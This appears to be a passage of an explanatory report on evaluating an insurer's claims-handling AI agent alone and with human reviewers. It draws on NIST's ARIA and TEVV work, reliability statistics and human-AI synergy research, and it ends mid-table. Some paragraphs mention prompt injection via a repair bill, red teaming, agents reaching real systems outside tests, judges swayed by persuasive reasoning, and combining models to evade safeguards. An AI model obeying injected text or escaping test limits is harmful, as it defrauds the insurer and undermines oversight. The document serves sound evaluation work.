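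Comments on the draft closed on 6 October 2026, and NIST does not appear to have published a revised version by late November. NIST had asked, among other things, which TEVV activities the framework does not address and how useful it is for novel systems. Both questions can reasonably be asked about human-agent configurations.

### ARIA's three levels of testing

NIST has also run tests with people. NIST (2025) reported on ARIA 0.1, the first pilot of its programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI. Organisations submitted chatbots, which NIST tested at three levels.

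- In **model testing**, the chatbot receives a fixed set of prompts.
- In **red teaming**, people try to make the chatbot break its rules.
- In **field testing**, people use the chatbot for an ordinary purpose and stop when they think they have the information they need.

NIST chose three tasks on everyday topics to represent more serious risks. In TV Spoilers, the chatbot should discuss a series without giving away the plot, which stands in for private or dangerous information that a system must withhold. In Meal Planner, it should respect a person's diet, and the task represents the risks of personalised systems. In Pathfinder, it should give correct travel information, and the risk is that it confidently states falsehoods.

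NIST counted a violation when the chatbot released prohibited content and also when it withheld content it was allowed to give. Counting both kinds of error would also suit the insurer, whose agent can harm customers by refusing valid claims and harm the company by paying invalid ones.

Before each of the three tasks, field testers talked with a chatbot about a topic of their choice. After each task, they rated the information for qualities such as accuracy and completeness, and said how much they trusted the chatbot and how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. Red teamers reported how many attacks they tried, how many worked and how much effort the attacks took.

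Seven annotators then judged 508 dialogues. They made 1,582 annotations, of which 964 concerned risk and only 62 concerned the dynamics of the dialogue. When asked whether the chatbot had violated a rule, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell 111 times. They gave no verdict in the other 223 risk annotations because of how they had answered an earlier question. They were undecided in 15% of the cases where they gave an answer, even though the rules were simple and covered everyday subjects such as television plots and dinner.

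NIST labels those judgments "non-calibrated", which usually means that the annotators had not aligned their standards with one another. In the calibrated set, annotators found a violation in 49 of 267 judgments (18%), compared with 29% of the clear yes and no answers in the non-calibrated set. The two sets may cover different conversations, so calibration may not explain the whole gap. The insurer should still expect something similar from its panel of senior adjusters, and should let them practise on the same claims before treating their decisions as the right answers.

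### How ARIA combines the scores

NIST combines the annotations and questionnaires in a "measurement tree", with individual answers at the bottom and a single score, the Contextual Robustness Index, at the top. Robustness here means that a system keeps performing well across different circumstances. Scores run up to 10, and a higher score means more risk. NIST published three example trees, each for a different chatbot on a different task.

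| Score | Application A, Pathfinder | Application B, TV Spoilers | Application C, Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns because both the application and the task differ. The figures within a column are more informative, and readers can use them to work out how the tree operates.

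In the field test of application B, the seven annotation scores average 3.58. The five questionnaire scores are 5.00, 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 0.00, and NIST's combined score for user perception is their median, 5.00. The field testing score is the average of 3.58 and 5.00, which is 4.29. The overall score is the highest of the scores for the three levels, also 4.29. Averaging the annotator and user scores and then taking the highest level score also reproduces the scores of the other two applications.

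These rules affect the result considerably. The questionnaire score of 0.00 was for whether the chatbot had revealed spoilers, so users saw no problem on the measure closest to the purpose of the task. They also found the information fairly accurate. The three scores of 5.00 were for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, which users rated in the middle of the scale. The chatbot seems to have avoided spoilers without helping people very much.

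The median hides this because the zero does not affect it. With an ordinary average of the same scores, user perception would be 3.33 instead of 5.00, the field-testing score would fall to 3.46, and red teaming would set the overall score at 3.55.

Taking the highest level as the overall score makes sense for safety, because a strong result in one test cannot cancel a bad result in another. But the overall score then does not reflect the two lower levels. If application C's field test result improved from 2.80 to zero, its overall score would still be 6.30. An insurer that used this rule might spend months training its reviewers without changing the overall score, because that score would still come from a test of the agent alone.

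NIST also waited until after the testing to match its questions to the concept it wanted to measure, validity and reliability. Choosing which answers count at that point leaves more room for chance or preference to shape the score. NIST plans to do the matching at the design stage in future, and the insurer can do so from the start.

### What people changed in the results

Field testing with people gave different scores from model testing with fixed prompts for applications B and C. Application B scored 2.29 in model testing and 4.29 in field testing, while application C scored 6.30 and 2.80. Higher scores indicate greater risk, so model testing alone would have made B look safer, and C riskier, than they looked in use.

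Part of that difference comes from the questions. Model testing has no users to fill in a questionnaire, and field testing included some annotation questions that model testing lacked. A fairer comparison uses only the five annotation questions that appear at both levels. The averages then come to:

- 0.72 in model testing and 2.13 in field testing for application A
- 2.29 and 2.88 for application B
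- 6.30 and 2.84 for application C

All three differences stay in the same direction, but B's shrinks from 2.0 points to 0.6, so most of the extra risk in its field test came from the additional questions and the users' own ratings.

The prompts probably explain C's high score in model testing. All eight were about a Fourth of July barbecue, and several were traps. One asked for hamburgers "the more raw, the better", others mentioned a nut allergy and coeliac disease, and the last asked whether the recipe shouldn't contain cheese. Field testers planned their own meals and presumably made few requests like these. Both results can be right because they describe different sets of conversations. The insurer also has to choose how many traps to include when it decides how many forged bills to put among its test claims.

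Users and annotators also disagreed. In the field tests of A and C, users' ratings implied less risk than annotators' judgments (1.67 against 3.06, and 2.03 against 3.56). For B, they implied more. The two groups answered different questions, so the results don't show which was right. But an insurer that asks only its reviewers whether the agent is reliable will learn how confident they are in it, which may not match how accurate it is.

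Three trees are too few to show how often field tests overturn model tests. The scores also have no margins of error, and NIST lists adding them as future work. Some questions may also distinguish poorly between chatbots. One annotation question about content scored 7.41 or 7.42 in all three field tests, although the chatbots and tasks differed.

ARIA's design leaves a larger gap for an insurer. Its field testers receive the chatbot's answers, whereas the insurer's reviewer is responsible for a decision. Testers said whether they trusted the chatbot, but finding out whether that trust was justified would require comparing it with when the chatbot was right or wrong. None of the three levels had people plan the meal or the trip without the chatbot, so the results do not show whether it helped. The chatbot also only sends messages, so the tests do not cover an agent with access to a payment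 account or customer files.

The red teaming is easier to adapt, with claimants as the attackers. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a later exercise, in October 2024, in which red teamers attacked office software from four suppliers. The organisers were the group Humane Intelligence and a US government partner, and they chose the red teamers from the 30 highest scorers in the ARIA pilot. Choosing skilled attackers makes sense for finding as many weaknesses as possible, but their success rate can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users will run into problems. The insurer could use its fraud investigators to find out how the agent can be deceived, and then use past claims to estimate how often claimants attempt deception.

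### Benchmarks, agents and uplift

NIST's work on agents has mostly proceeded separately from its tests with people. Its draft guide to automated benchmarks, from early 2026, covers both language models and agent systems. *NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance* (Smith, 2026) reports that NIST considers such benchmarks most suitable for structured, stable tasks with verifiable answers. It considers them less effective when the task is subjective, changing, or involves a human in the loop. The guide would therefore help the insurer run the test on its 1,000 closed claims properly, but by NIST's own judgment it is poorly suited to the trial with reviewers.

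The same applies to a programme that NIST launched in July 2026. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, NIST hides datasets from developers so that no one can train a model on the test, and scores different models with the same metrics. The first tasks concern quantum science, genomics and public safety. Outside organisations can contribute their own data and learn how leading models perform on it. Hiding the test data is worth copying, because a high score on the closed claims means little if the insurer's vendor has already seen them.

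NIST has started a standards initiative for agents, and in slides from April, NIST (2026) lists measuring and evaluating them as an area of continuing research. It is also exploring how to identify software agents and authorise what they do, which is relevant to the permissions entry in the insurer's record. In another presentation, NIST calls governance designed for predictive AI "brittle" when applied to agents. A predictive system, such as one that estimates the probability of fraud, produces a number for someone to use, whereas an agent acts on that number without waiting for a person, so checking the output may be too late to prevent damage.

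MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports on a NIST workshop with more than 400 participants, some of whom warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. NIST now plans voluntary principles for incidents in which a highly capable agent goes beyond its intended task during training or evaluation. Because a test can therefore cause harm, an insurer that runs forged claims through its agent should connect the payment tool to a dummy account.

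*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a NIST draft, is the newest of these documents and the closest in subject to the insurer's question. NIST opened it for comment on 24 November 2026 and will take comments until 22 February. "SI" stands for super intelligence, which is the Trump administration's term for AI, according to MeriTalk. Researchers usually use "uplift" to mean how much better people perform with access to AI than people without it. Such a comparison would show the insurer whether its adjusters decide claims better with the agent, but not whether the agent would do better still without them.

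### A separate place for people in US defence testing

In April 2024 the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office issued guides that treat model testing, human-systems integration and operational testing separately. Human-systems integration is the engineering discipline of fitting equipment to the people who operate it. At the insurer, it would cover whether a reviewer can find the relevant clause on the screen, understand the proposal and stay alert through a four-hour shift. Operational testing would then test the agent and the reviewers together on real queues in the claims office.

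This division gives people their own test and lets testers find a weak model or a confusing screen before the expensive trial. NIST's warning about taking systems apart still applies, because a good model and a good screen can pass separately, yet reviewers may still approve too much after seeing the agent be right for a month. Only the operational test could show this, if it lasts long enough.

### How specifically the frameworks treat agents and people together

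The table compares the NIST documents from the insurer's point of view. All of them are voluntary, so the last column shows only how far each document has progressed.

| Document | What it tests | Where people come in | What it measures | What the insurer has to add | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | Any AI system in its setting | Roles, oversight, operator proficiency | Whatever the organisation selects | Tests and thresholds | Published in 2023 |
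| Outline of a TEVV standard | Any AI system | As a source of complexity, and through interviews | Whether the system meets stated objectives | The design of the test | Outline |
| TEVV-Athlon | Any AI system, including agents | Wherever the organisation puts them | Blocks that the organisation defines | Events that include reviewers | First public draft |
| ARIA 0.1 | Chatbots | As attackers, users and annotators | Risk scores from annotations and questionnaires | An agent, a reviewer with authority, and a comparison without AI | Completed pilot |
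| Draft guide to automated benchmarks | Language models and agents | Not in the tests themselves | Scores on structured tasks | Any trial with people | First public draft |

None of these documents gives the insurer a ready-made test for an agent whose proposals a person approves. The AI Risk Management Framework refers to human-AI configurations most directly but offers the least on measuring them. The outline gives the best reasons for testing people and AI together. The benchmark guide covers agents but contains little about people. ARIA includes people, but its chatbots cannot act.

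TEVV-Athlon is the best place for the insurer to start because it can incorporate all the other methods. The insurer can use the benchmark guide to design the Event in which the agent works alone, and ARIA's red teaming to design the attempt to deceive the agent. ARIA's questionnaires are useful for asking reviewers about their experience, as long as the insurer also records whether they were right to trust the agent. NIST's published methods offer little guidance on the Events in which reviewers work with and without the agent, so the insurer has to use research on human-AI teams for those.

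## Testing the agent before people are added

In the insurer's plan, the agent first works through 1,000 closed claims alone. Each claim takes several steps, and each step affects the next. Engineers developed most software tests for programs that behave more simply.

*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) describes five mismatches between conventional software testing and agents. Testers expect the same input to produce the same result, but an agent may take a different route each time. They expect to judge the whole from tests of its parts, but agents often fail because of how the model, memory and tools work together. Requirements usually specify inputs and outputs, which is difficult for an instruction such as "escalate appropriately". Test environments are stable, while an agent depends on live services and people's replies. Testers also tend to establish correctness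 before release, but an agent can drift afterwards as its memory or workflow changes.

Ordinary tests are still necessary, though they cover a smaller share of what can go wrong. For example, the insurer should check that the payment tool rejects a negative amount, whichever agent uses it.

### Eight assumptions behind existing tests

Richard and colleagues derived eight assumptions about the system being tested from the 240 practices in their 26 documents, keeping only those that a method's description stated or directly implied. Three concern specifiability, or whether testers can describe the system well enough in advance to derive tests. Three concern stability, and one concerns composability, or whether evidence about the parts still holds once they work together. The last concerns supervisability, or whether a human operator can control the system. Supervisability depends on people,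 so it belongs with the tests of reliance and supervision.

The first assumption is that testers can sort behaviour into classes and try one case from each. In one of the military scenarios, an agent proposes two reassignments. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other moves the unit that screens the main force, an hour before that force goes into action. A tester who classes both as "unit reassignment" and tries only the first will miss the dangerous one.

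An agent decides for itself what to look up, so testers also cannot rely on their usual assumption that they know the inputs. If the insurer raises the amount of a claim to see how the proposal changes, the agent may consult different records as well, and the testers cannot easily tell whether the amount or the records changed the proposal. The text the agent retrieves can even contain instructions that a check on the file's format would not catch, such as a line in a repair bill telling it to approve payment.

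A third assumption is that the set of connected systems stays the same. When another country's system joins a military coalition's network, the certified list of connections becomes out of date. Similarly, if the vendor connects the insurer's agent to a contractor's booking service, the agent can then order repairs that no test covered.

The first stability assumption is repeatability, which means that repeated runs should be independent samples of the same process. Richard and colleagues imagine two military staffs who give a planning agent the same problem and receive different plans, although neither staff made a mistake. An expert can judge each plan, but evaluating the agent requires knowing how much its plans vary between runs.

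Testers also assume that evidence remains valid until someone changes the system, so they can miss changes in behavior that come from an agent's own notes. For example, an agent could read one inflated bill, note that the contractor overcharges, and reduce its offers on that contractor's bills for months, while the version number stays the same and nobody orders a retest.

The remaining stability assumption is that the objective stays fixed. An agent that reorders a commander's priorities may have received new intelligence or misread the commander's intent, and testers cannot tell which from the output alone. They face the same problem if the insurer's agent starts proposing more partial payments during a backlog.

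The composability scenario has three agents that plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each plan is sound on its own, but the three are based on different positions and timetables. The contradiction appears only when another agent combines the plans.

Richard and colleagues inferred all of this strain from the properties of agents and descriptions of test methods, and did not measure it. Their review shows where a good test result could mislead, but not how often it does. Classified military programmes may already have solved some of the problems.

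### Setting up the runs

Testing an agent takes more preparation than writing a list of questions. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) defines a task as a description, a starting state, a set of tools and a verifier that compares the final state with the starting state and returns success or failure. For the insurer, the description is the claim and the agent's instructions. The starting state is a copy of the policy database from when the claim arrived and an empty agent memory. The tools are those in the configuration record, and the verifier compares the agent's proposal with the panel's decision.

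*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) contains tests of this kind for customer service. One set of 115 tasks takes place in a fictional shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent can use the shop's database and must follow the shop's policy, while a language model plays the customer. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If only the return or the exchange is possible, she wants the one that saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. After the conversation, a program passes the agent only if the database matches the only correct outcome and the agent told her both amounts.

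Yao and colleagues needed several rounds to write tasks with a single correct outcome. They wrote an instruction, ran an agent, read the trajectory and removed ambiguities. They then ran every shop task more than 40 times and inspected those with few or no successes, since an agent can also fail because the task is faulty. The insurer can check its panel's answers the same way. If the agent gives the same "wrong" answer on a claim nearly every time, a senior adjuster should reread the file before counting the answer as an error.

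Testers have to restore the starting state after each run. Otherwise the first run may leave a draft payment in the file, so the second run starts with a different claim. They also have to isolate the test from real systems. Richard and colleagues point to failures in cybersecurity evaluations that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, in which agents reached real systems outside the test.

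*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends that the record of each run include at least the task, the trial, the software versions, the budget, the length of the run, how it ended and the agent's full set-up. Most of the set-up is already in the insurer's configuration record. The other items let the insurer trace a change in the results to its cause. For example, if the success rate falls after an update and most of the new failures happened because the agent ran out of budget, the insurer might restore the old results by raising the budget. The paper also says that the cost per success should include failed attempts, recovery and review effort, which the vendor's price per claim probably leaves out.

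### Success in every run

An agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, so running each task once reveals little about the agent's consistency. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that researchers still often report only the first-attempt success rate, frequently from a single run.

Repeated runs let a tester estimate two different probabilities. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which suits a programmer who can generate several solutions and keep whichever passes the tests. Pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced for work such as customer service, is the chance that all k attempts succeed. Pass^k is more relevant to the insurer's agent, because the agent makes one proposal per claim and nobody picks the best of eight.

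If testers run each task n times and c of those runs succeed, the estimate is

pass^k = the average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k).

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c that succeeded. With nine successes in ten runs and k = 2, C(c, k) / C(n, k) is 36/45, or 80%.

The chance that an agent succeeds in all k runs falls quickly as k grows. If the runs are independent, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row.

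A precise estimate of pass^k requires many more than k runs. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten runs. Its estimated pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%, which the paper interprets as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. Ten successes would have given an estimate of 100%, nine 20%, and seven zero. The estimates are right on average over many repetitions of the test, but a single one can be far off. Pass^8 also describes repeated runs of the same task, whereas eight users would bring different problems.

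Inconsistency is still common in current models. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested agents three times on each of its multi-stage analytical tasks. On one group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash made every decision correctly in at least one attempt on 54% of the tasks, but in all three attempts on only 31%. On another group, 11 of 13 agents did not complete any task correctly all three times. Some agents are steady on one kind of task and erratic on another, so the insurer could not tell from an overall figure which claims to worry about. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) cites the Toolathlon benchmark, on which 22.5% of model-task pairs had both successes and failures.

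*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks by whether the agent solves them in every run, in some runs or in none. The insurer could send the claims that the agent never gets right straight to an adjuster. The claims with mixed results deserve a closer look, because the agent can evidently do them, and comparing a successful run with a failed one may show where it goes wrong.

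### Why dependence matters

The 43% above assumes that every claim has the same 90% chance of success and that each run is independent of the others. Neither is likely to hold exactly. Here are three invented agents, all with an average success rate of 90%:

| Where the 90% comes from | Chance of eight successes in eight runs |
|---|---|
| Every claim succeeds 90% of the time | 43% |
| Half the claims always succeed, and the other half succeed 80% of the time | 58% |
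| Nine claims in ten always succeed, and the tenth always fails | 90% |

The third agent is the easiest to manage if the insurer can recognise the claims it gets wrong, whereas the first might get any claim wrong.

In 2024, Yao and colleagues found that the model GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of attempts at the shop tasks. If every task had been equally hard, it would have had about a 2% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. It actually did so about 25% of the time, presumably because it solved some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever.

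Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, treat runs as independent only once the task is fixed. This lets them separate two sources of uncertainty in the average success rate. If testers run M tasks N times each, and ρ is a task's own probability of success, the variance of the average is

(τ² + E[ρ(1 − ρ)] / N) / M,

where τ² is the variance of ρ across tasks and E is the average over tasks. More runs of each task reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both.

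If the insurer can run the second agent in the table 800 times, eight runs on each of 100 claims give a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, and one run on each of 800 claims gives about 1.1 points. Using more claims gives a more precise average, but a single run per claim cannot show which row of the table the agent belongs in. A reasonable compromise would be to run the agent once on all 1,000 closed claims and eight times on a random 100 of them. The formula assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the work. As Milletarì and Kundu point out, more runs cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

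Runs of the same task can also affect each other or fail for a shared reason. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) mentions a common prompt template and stored data as possible causes. It proves that runs under such shared conditions are more likely to all succeed, and less likely to include at least one success, than independent runs with the same average success rate.

A higher chance of unbroken success means that the failures come together. Suppose the price database is out of date on one day in ten, and the agent gets every claim wrong on those days and every claim right on the others. Its average is still 90%. If the insurer does all its testing in one afternoon, it will see the agent get either every claim right or every claim wrong, and will learn little more from 800 runs than from one. In service, a few reviewers could have to catch several hundred wrong proposals on a bad day, all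 with the same error. The insurer should spread its runs over several days and compare the results between days.

Steps within a run also depend on one another, because one wrong step makes the next more likely to go wrong. They are therefore not separate trials. Testing an agent on 100 claims, with 20 steps each, gives 100 results for estimating its success rate. Counting the 2,000 steps as separate results would make the margin of error look much too small.

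### Other kinds of reliability

An agent that succeeds every time it repeats a task can still be unreliable in other ways. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and gives formulas for each.

Its measure of consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. On a single task, an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. An agent that wrongly refuses the same valid claim every time is therefore perfectly consistent, so the insurer has to read this score together with the success rate.

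Testers can measure robustness by dividing the agent's success rate when something breaks by its normal success rate. If the agent gets 94% of claims right normally and 80% when the price database responds slowly, the ratio is 0.85. To test predictability, they check whether the agent expresses more confidence on tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. This is essential if the agent will hand over only the claims it is unsure about.

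Safety covers how many tasks involve a broken rule and how much harm the violations could do. The paper weights a minor violation at 0.25, a medium one at 0.5 and a severe one at 1. On that scale, four minor violations count as much as one severe one, which may not suit the insurer. Opening an irrelevant page of the claimant's own file four times is much less harmful than sending her medical records to a stranger. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic, so an average can hide the catastrophic ones. The insurer should list severe violations individually.

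### Judging the path

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their check of the final database can miss a broken rule. For example, the shop's policy requires the customer's confirmation before a return, but an agent that doesn't ask for it can still leave the database in the correct state, and the program will count the attempt as a success.

Rules about the order of events can catch this. The insurer might require the agent to open the policy before drafting a payment, and to send nothing to the claimant until a reviewer approves the proposal. A short program can check the log of tool calls against these rules, even when the agent words its proposals differently each time or the vendor replaces the model. But someone has to define the events and write the rules, and the program will miss any violation nobody anticipated.

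Other methods examine individual steps, such as whether the agent chose a suitable tool, entered the right policy number and used the result correctly. Experts can label each step as good or bad, but that is slow and expensive for long trajectories, so developers also build automatic checks into the agent's workflow. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* measures the coverage of these checks as the share of required checks that ran before their deadline.

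That figure can make the agent look better than it is. Suppose each claim requires nine checks on the format of documents and one check that the policy was in force on the day of the damage. If the policy check never runs, coverage is still 90%. The paper therefore recommends reporting coverage separately for each type of requirement. It also cautions that coverage measures only whether the checks ran, not how good they were.

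Some judgments are too open-ended for such rules, for example whether the agent gave fair weight to two conflicting reports about a leak. For these, testers increasingly use a model-based judge, a language model that scores the trajectory against a rubric of written criteria. Some judges can also gather their own evidence before scoring. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which judges of this kind came close to human annotators on software tasks.

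Other results they cite are less encouraging:

- In the first benchmark that compared judges of agent trajectories with expert annotations, no judge did well on every type of task.
- Judges changed their verdicts when researchers reworded the rubric without changing its meaning.
- When researchers altered an agent's stated reasoning but left its actions the same, the rate of false positives rose by up to 90%.

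The last result is especially worrying for the insurer because it suggests that an agent can get a better score by explaining bad decisions more persuasively. Showing the judge only the tool calls and the documents may help, but the insurer would have to test whether that makes the verdicts more accurate.

Richard and colleagues conclude that such judges are better suited to exploration and triage than to certification. The insurer could have a judge read all 1,000 trajectories and send the suspicious ones to the senior adjusters. The adjusters should also read a random sample of the trajectories the judge passed, to find out what it misses. The test report should include the model used as the judge and the exact wording of the rubric, since changing either can change the scores.

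### NIST's measurement probes

NIST is developing a narrower use of model-based judges. Its *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI* describes automated tools that check whether a set of trusted documents supports an agent's factual claims. To test the tools, NIST built an agent that selects relevant passages from a collection of documents and writes a report with citations. A language model then examines each citation with three probes.

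A citation is faithful if the source supports the claim, complete if the agent conveyed the source's full message, and sufficient if the source is strong enough for the agent's conclusion. In the insurer's case, a proposal's citation would be unfaithful if the cited clause didn't mention burst pipes. It would be incomplete if the clause excluded burst pipes but made an exception for frost, and the agent left out the exception. If the agent accused the contractor of fraud because one item costs more than the list price, the citation would be insufficient, because the price list is real evidence but far too weak for the accusation.

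The system stores each verdict and its rationale in an audit trail next to the report. A reviewer can then see which passage supports which statement without searching the policy, and testers can count how often each kind of failure occurs.

NIST can run the probes after the agent has finished or while it is still working. NIST's *Building Measurement Probes into Agentic AI Ecosystems*, a set of slides from April 2026, explains that the agent could use the feedback to correct its report before anyone sees it. That could improve the reports. But an agent that revises its work until it passes the probes will score well on them by design, so the insurer would need a separate measure, such as the panel's judgment.

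The probes also don't test whether an agent finds the right documents, which is part of what makes agents hard to test. NIST chose a fixed collection of documents to remove that problem. If the insurer's agent never fetched the plumber's report, its proposal could be wrong even though all its citations passed. The probes are language models with rubrics, so they may share the weaknesses of other model-based judges. The slides list evaluating whether the probes improve accuracy as a next step, and NIST is still asking organisations to share their measurement problems and examples from practice.

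### Several agents together

The insurer's vendor might offer three agents instead of one. The first reads the policy, the second compares the repair bill with usual prices, and the third turns their reports into a proposal. Testing each one separately would be cheaper.

In ordinary software, a specification fixes what passes between the parts. Richard and colleagues point out that agents write their own messages to each other as they work, often in plain language. If two agents write reports for a third, testers who give the third agent only tidy sample reports will not know how it handles the reports that the other two actually write.

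Several things can go wrong even if each agent does its own job. The policy agent may assume a burst pipe while the price agent assumes a slow leak, because each has seen different documents. Agents can also come to treat a guess as fact as it passes along the chain: the first writes that frost probably caused the damage, the second refers to "the frost damage", and the third bases a refusal on it. If all three run on the same model, they may be prone to the same mistakes and so unlikely to notice each other's. In studies that Richard and colleagues cite, the choice of framework for linking the agents affected performance about as much as the choice of model.

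In one experiment, two models each complied with harmful requests less than 3% of the time when an attacker used them separately, but the attacker obtained unsafe output 43% of the time by using them together. Good results from testing each model separately therefore cannot establish that the combination is safe. The attacker deliberately combined the models to get around their safeguards, so the figures do not predict how often an ordinary team of agents fails.

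Extra agents also worsen the combinatorial explosion that NIST warned about. Using the example of a satellite network, *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) notes that the number of possible tests grows exponentially with the number of agents. One method it proposes is a covering array, a set of tests that includes every combination of values for, say, any two factors. If each of the insurer's three agents has three versions and there are four types of claim, there are 108 possible combinations, but 12 well-chosen tests can cover every pair.

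The saving depends on the assumption that most faults involve only a few factors. Richard and colleagues warn that nobody has validated this assumption for systems of agents. The 12 tests will reveal a fault that occurs whenever two particular versions are used together, but they may miss one that needs three factors at once. The testers must also know the relevant factors beforehand, and a failed test does not necessarily identify the cause.

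Each of the 12 tests also needs to be run more than once. According to a study that Richard and colleagues cite, seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported effects smaller than the variation between runs. An insurer that ran each arrangement of its agents once could easily choose one that did well by chance.

A useful way to test the three agents is to plant a mistake, such as a wrong date for the damage in the first agent's report, and see whether the other two notice it, ignore it or build on it. Repeating this at each handover shows the testers where errors spread, which they could not learn from the score for the final proposal. If the insurer later replaces one of the agents, it has to test the team again, even if the new agent did better than the old one when each was tested alone.

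### What researchers have studied

The insurer will find far more help with some of these tests than with others. Mirto and colleagues screened 4,767 publications from January 2019 to March 2026, selected 262 on validating agents and other autonomous systems, and classified each by its main subject.

| Main subject | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, such as completing tasks | 105 | 40% |
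| Safety | 61 | 23% |
| Several agents working together | 47 | 18% |
| Regulation and evidence for regulators | 35 | 13% |
| Whether evidence stays valid over time | 14 | 5% |

Of the 105 papers on behaviour, 97 contributed a benchmark, as did 36 of the 47 papers on multiple agents. None of those 47 offered a way to detect changes in a team of agents after deployment. Mirto and colleagues found that even strong benchmarks mostly measure whether an agent completes the task, and that auditing the agent's trajectory is not yet a standard requirement.

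These counts measure how much researchers have published, not how good the methods are, since the survey did not assess the quality of the studies. A single reviewer selected the papers. The regulatory share is particularly uncertain because it drops from 13% to 4% if one excludes papers that came only from the database of IEEE, an engineering association. Work on validity over time ranks last or ties for last under nearly every alternative count that Mirto and colleagues tried. The exception is pre-2025 research, where papers on security against attackers are even fewer if one counts them separately from other safety work. Mirto and colleagues also cite a review of 49 healthcare agents that found almost no monitoring for drift after deployment.

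The insurer can therefore choose among many published test designs for its 1,000 closed claims, but there is much less guidance on how long the result remains valid once the price list changes or the agent starts keeping notes.

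## Comparing the configuration with the human and the agent alone

The insurer's plan includes tests of the agent alone, of reviewers alone and of the two together. Researchers call these three conditions arms, a term from medical trials. If H is the performance of the human alone, A that of the agent alone and T that of the two together, then

augmentation = T − H

synergy = T − max(H, A),

where max(H, A) is the higher of the two. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, make the same two comparisons across a large set of experiments.

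Augmentation is the right measure when legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. If a person has to decide every claim, the insurer only needs to know whether that person decides better with the agent. Synergy matters when the insurer can choose any of the three arms. If synergy is negative, either the reviewers or the agent would do better alone on the measure used in the test.

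### One agent and two queues

Suppose reviewers alone decide 85% of the 1,000 claims correctly and the agent alone decides 90%. When the two work together, a reviewer can correct the agent's wrong proposals or overturn its right ones, and how often each happens depends on the queue.

| | Time to check | Fast queue |
|---|---|---|
| Right proposals from the agent | 900 | 900 |
| Right proposals that the reviewer spoils | 27 | 45 |
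| Wrong proposals that the reviewer corrects | 60 | 20 |
| Correct final decisions | 933 (93.3%) | 875 (87.5%) |
| Augmentation | +8.3 points | +2.5 points |
| Synergy | +3.3 points | −2.5 points |

In the fast queue, the human and agent together do better than the human alone but no better than the agent alone (augmentation without synergy), even though both queues use the same agent. An insurer that didn't test the agent alone would see an improvement in both queues and miss this difference.

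The condition for review to help is simple. If reviewers correct a share c of the wrong proposals and spoil a share s of the right ones, the pair beats the agent when c(1 − A) > sA, or

c / s > A / (1 − A).

When an agent is right 90% of the time, adding human review improves accuracy only if the share of the agent's errors that reviewers correct is more than 9 times the share of its right answers that they spoil. Reviewers with time to check correct 60% of the errors and spoil 3% of the right answers, a ratio of 20, so they raise accuracy above the agent's own. In the fast queue they correct 20% and spoil 5%, a ratio of 4, so they lower it.

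A more accurate agent is harder for reviewers to improve on. At 98% accuracy, the share of the agent's errors that reviewers correct has to be more than 49 times the share of its correct answers that they spoil. If careful reviewers still corrected 60% of the errors and spoiled 3% of the correct answers, the pair would score 96.3%, 1.7 points below the agent alone. This is another reason to repeat the trial with reviewers after the vendor replaces the model.

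Small trials can easily miss differences of this size. With 1,000 claims, the 95% margin of error on the careful reviewers' synergy is about ±1.8 points, if each claim counts as an independent observation. With the 300 claims in the insurer's planned trial, it would be about ±3.3 points, as large as the gain.

The insurer also has to decide how to score the agent alone on claims it would normally hand over. It can force the agent to decide them or count them as failures, and it should report which it did. Some tasks have no baseline because a human or an AI cannot do them alone, such as a claim that requires someone to visit the house while the agent searches the records. Vaccaro and colleagues left such tasks out.

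### What the 2024 meta-analysis found

A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers from January 2020 to June 2023 that included all three arms. Because some experiments measured accuracy and others error or quality, the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. Values around 0.2 conventionally count as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

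On average, the combinations did better than humans alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. The table shows the results for synergy.

| Experiments | Average synergy (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
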